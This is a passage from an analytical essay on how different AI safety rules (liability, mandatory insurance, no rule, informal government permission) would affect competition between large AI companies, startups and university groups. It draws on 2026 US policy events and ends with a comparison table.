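Such a rule would also raise the large company's own costs. In the earlier example based on Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant company could charge $4 more per subscriber when its rivals' costs rose by $9. If liability raised its own costs by $9 as well, it would earn $5 less per subscriber, so asking for such a rule would be a poor way to protect itself from competition.

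Liability grows with use, however, and use doesn't always bring in money. If a university group publishes a free model and a million people use it, damage of $1 per user would total $1 million, the group's annual budget. The developers of some of the most popular open-weight models would be in the same position. Courts might excuse a developer for what strangers do with a modified copy, but the developer would have to publish the model before finding out.

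Catastrophes are different again, because a single user can cause one. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance over a year of helping someone do $1 billion of damage. If the large company made the model, it can pay the whole claim, so its expected cost is $10 million. A startup with $20 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected cost is $200,000. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, since it can't pay what a court orders.

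Liability therefore costs startups less than it should, and victims bear the rest. That helps startups compete, but it also gives them less reason to prevent a disaster, as Rogers's results for medical devices suggest. Startups would lose some of this advantage when selling to careful customers. A bank that might face claims over an AI system would want a supplier that could cover them, which a company with $20 million can't credibly promise to do.

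### Insurance brings the tests back

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance so that victims get paid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a narrow mandate for frontier AI, covering catastrophic rather than routine risks. Cristian Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the question, though he says his employer did not fund the research.

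Full insurance cover for the example above would cost at least $10 million a year. That is more than the $7.2 million test, and it equals half the startup's budget, 2 per cent of the medium company's revenue and 0.02 per cent of the large company's. Cover limited to $100 million would cost at least $1 million. An insurer that knew the startup's model had only a 0.01 per cent chance of causing the disaster could charge about $100,000 for full cover, but it would first need some evidence that the chance was that low.

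An insurer would probably ask for tests. Trout writes that insurers keep clients from becoming careless by setting prices for individual clients, monitoring them, and refusing cover to those that don't follow certain safety practices. In other industries, insurers have enforced private safety codes and audited how clients manage risk. A startup exempt from a legal duty to test might still have to test under its insurance contract.

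An insurer can charge more when the evidence is doubtful, which an approval regulator usually can't do. If the extra charge were $1 million, the startup could pay it out of an expected profit of $5 million. Insurance could therefore protect competition better than approval regulation, provided that insurers can price the risk. But there is no long record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and insurers may refuse to cover a risk they don't understand.

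Trout also describes cases in which insurers underpriced their cover to win customers, or encouraged clients to complete checklists and hide information. Cheap cover would help startups for a while, but the insurer might be unable to pay claims.

The kind of insurer also matters. A large company can often spread risk across its own operations, while a small one can't, so some scholars Trout cites think insurance helps competition. But he believes insurers would improve safety most if a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, covered a few major AI developers. He would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover only itself.

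Under that plan, most startups would need no cover until they became large. A startup that applied to join at that point would depend on an insurer owned by its biggest competitors. The members could reasonably reject a reckless developer, since they would share its losses, but they might use the same argument against a careful one. The North Carolina dentists had a similar power over teeth whitening. A law could give newcomers a right to join on published terms and have independent directors decide disputes.

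### No formal rule

If there is no formal rule, a startup can release its model without a test, an audit or a lawyer. This removes the legal barrier, but chips, data and researchers still cost as much as before.

Even if no official test is required, cautious customers may demand assurance. A startup that has to answer ten different questionnaires from ten banks could spend more than it would on one official test, and each bank can avoid the work of assessing the startup by buying from Google. A credible certificate could help an unknown developer, but without a common standard, each buyer has to decide which certificates to trust. Universities and developers who give their models away would mostly avoid this problem.

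Having no rule may also be temporary. An accident could lead a frightened legislature to pass a harsher law than it would have passed earlier. By then the large companies would have spent years building their testing teams, while startups would have to hire testers at the same time as their competitors.

In the United States, a new AI ability was enough to change policy. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, recall that the Trump administration rescinded Biden's testing requirement on its first day, calling it overly burdensome. About 17 months later, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown advanced cyber abilities, the same administration was restricting who could use new models. The government moved quickly from no rule to control, and the leading companies rather than small developers faced the restrictions first.

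### A voluntary programme and two restricted releases

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It required agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to select those partners. Under the order, nothing in the section setting out these measures authorised mandatory licensing.

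Ten days later, Anthropic received an export control directive to block all foreign nationals from two models it had released that week, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way past Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall. Its statement, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

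Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was doing so at the government's request, and said it did not want this to become the long-term default. Quartz (2026) quoted a memo in which Altman said the government was approving access customer by customer. About 20 organisations got the model at first. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that Anthropic received permission, also on 26 June, to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

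OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public about two weeks later. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission after more testing by CAISI. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted", and described any tests and meetings as voluntary.

The official was right that the June order didn't require permission. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two models, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate. (It had also been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before that happened, so fear can't be the whole explanation.)

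### Ball's complaint about unknown requirements

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who has criticised its recent decisions, argued that it would create involuntary licensing. Later that June, he wrote in *What Should Be Done*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that events had proved him right. (The essay carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views.) His main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. He expected officials to refuse every broad release until they had a standard they were comfortable with.

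Ball also doubted that the government could write a good standard soon. By his account, it had hired a head of CAISI with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days, and the rest of the staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under a stop-work order. Until there is a good standard, delays cost a company a lot of money, because it recovers a large part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

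His prediction of constant refusal was too strong, since GPT-5.6 came out soon afterwards. His complaint about secrecy was better supported. The administration finished the framework for voluntary reviews in early August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

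Ball did not object to all regulation. He thought the security concerns were serious, and he compared AI companies to cryptocurrency companies, which came to prefer clear rules after years of unpredictable enforcement.

### Why unwritten standards reward access

Unless the government publishes its test, the startup has to guess what evidence to collect before it spends $10 million on a model. If an official explained what the government wants to see, and this raised the startup's chance of approval from 60 to 90 per cent, its expected earnings would rise from $9 million to $13.5 million, making the conversation worth $4.5 million. Publishing the test would give everyone the same information for free.

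Large companies can get such conversations. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 directly with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. If a Washington office costs $2 million a year, it would take a tenth of the startup's budget and 0.004 per cent of the large company's revenue. OpenAI also used 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to try to break GPT-5.6's defences, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Without a stated requirement, a smaller company can't tell whether half as much testing would have been enough.

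Access also affects the content of the rules. Trump was ready to sign a nearly identical order in May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony after what *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes as an overnight pressure campaign by figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI. The signed order gave the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the earlier draft. The shorter period would save the startup about $3.3 million in running costs.

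The August briefing worried some companies that weren't invited. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that these companies might not volunteer for the programme because they knew too little about it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Accounts conflict on who saw the framework first. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies had not yet seen details on the morning of the meeting.

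On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised it for rejecting mandatory licensing. But he warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the review could become a bottleneck that only the best-funded incumbents can get through. He cited two precedents from the 1990s, export controls on encryption and the Clipper Chip, a government proposal for encryption that officials could unlock.

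So far, though, the restrictions have mostly hurt the largest companies. A startup whose model was far weaker than Mythos could keep selling it while Anthropic's best models were offline. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt many of the incumbents' lower-cost rivals. The claim that testing entrenches the largest companies is therefore a forecast about what will happen when smaller developers reach the classified threshold without OpenAI's contacts.

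Size doesn't guarantee good relations with officials, either. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the administration and received an order, while OpenAI received a request. Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI hadn't, so the difference doesn't prove bias. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether officials treated the two companies alike. By its own terms, the June order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thought officials had misapplied it would need another legal basis for a challenge.

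Informal permission can also affect competition among customers. The organisations that received GPT-5.6 early had about two weeks to use it before their competitors could. A startup that builds its product on a rented model could lose customers during that time, even though no testing rule applied to the startup.

Officials have good reasons to keep test questions secret, but they could publish the kinds of evidence they accept, the deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. Stern's finding that medical device approvals became much quicker after the FDA issued guidelines suggests that publishing this information would help later entrants considerably. A written standard can still favour incumbents if their employees write it, although startups can read it and object.

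### The rules compared

The table assumes that each of the four hypothetical developers wants to release a model that might be near a threshold. Entries marked E are based on evidence, some of it from medicine or from a single case, while those marked R are based on reasoning or invented figures. Most of the evidence concerns large companies, because they reached the frontier first.

| Rule | Large company, $50 billion | Medium company, $500 million | Startup, $20 million | University group, $1 million |
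|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer proves safety | Gains if the cost drives out rivals (E) | Can pay, but releases less often (R) | May never start the project (E) | Can't pay for a human trial (R) |
| Regulator proves danger | Can contest findings in court (E) | Can afford an occasional dispute (R) | Saves the cost of testing, but may give in if challenged (R) | Saves the cost of testing, but can't afford a dispute (R) |
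| Liability, insurance optional | Has assets to lose, so has more reason to prevent harm (E) | Could go bankrupt after a catastrophe (R) | Pays little of the cost of a catastrophe (R) | May owe damages for a model that earns nothing (R) |
| Liability, full insurance required | Pays 0.02 per cent of revenue (R) | Pays 2 per cent of revenue (R) | Pays half its budget (R) | Would owe ten times its budget (R) |
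| No formal rule | Risks sudden restrictions (E) | Has to reassure cautious customers (R) | Can release freely, but lacks a trusted name (R) | Can release freely (R) |
| Informal permission | Faces delays, but can meet the officials who decide (E) | Needs staff in Washington (R) | Has to build its model without knowing the standard (R) | Depends on an exemption for open models (R) |
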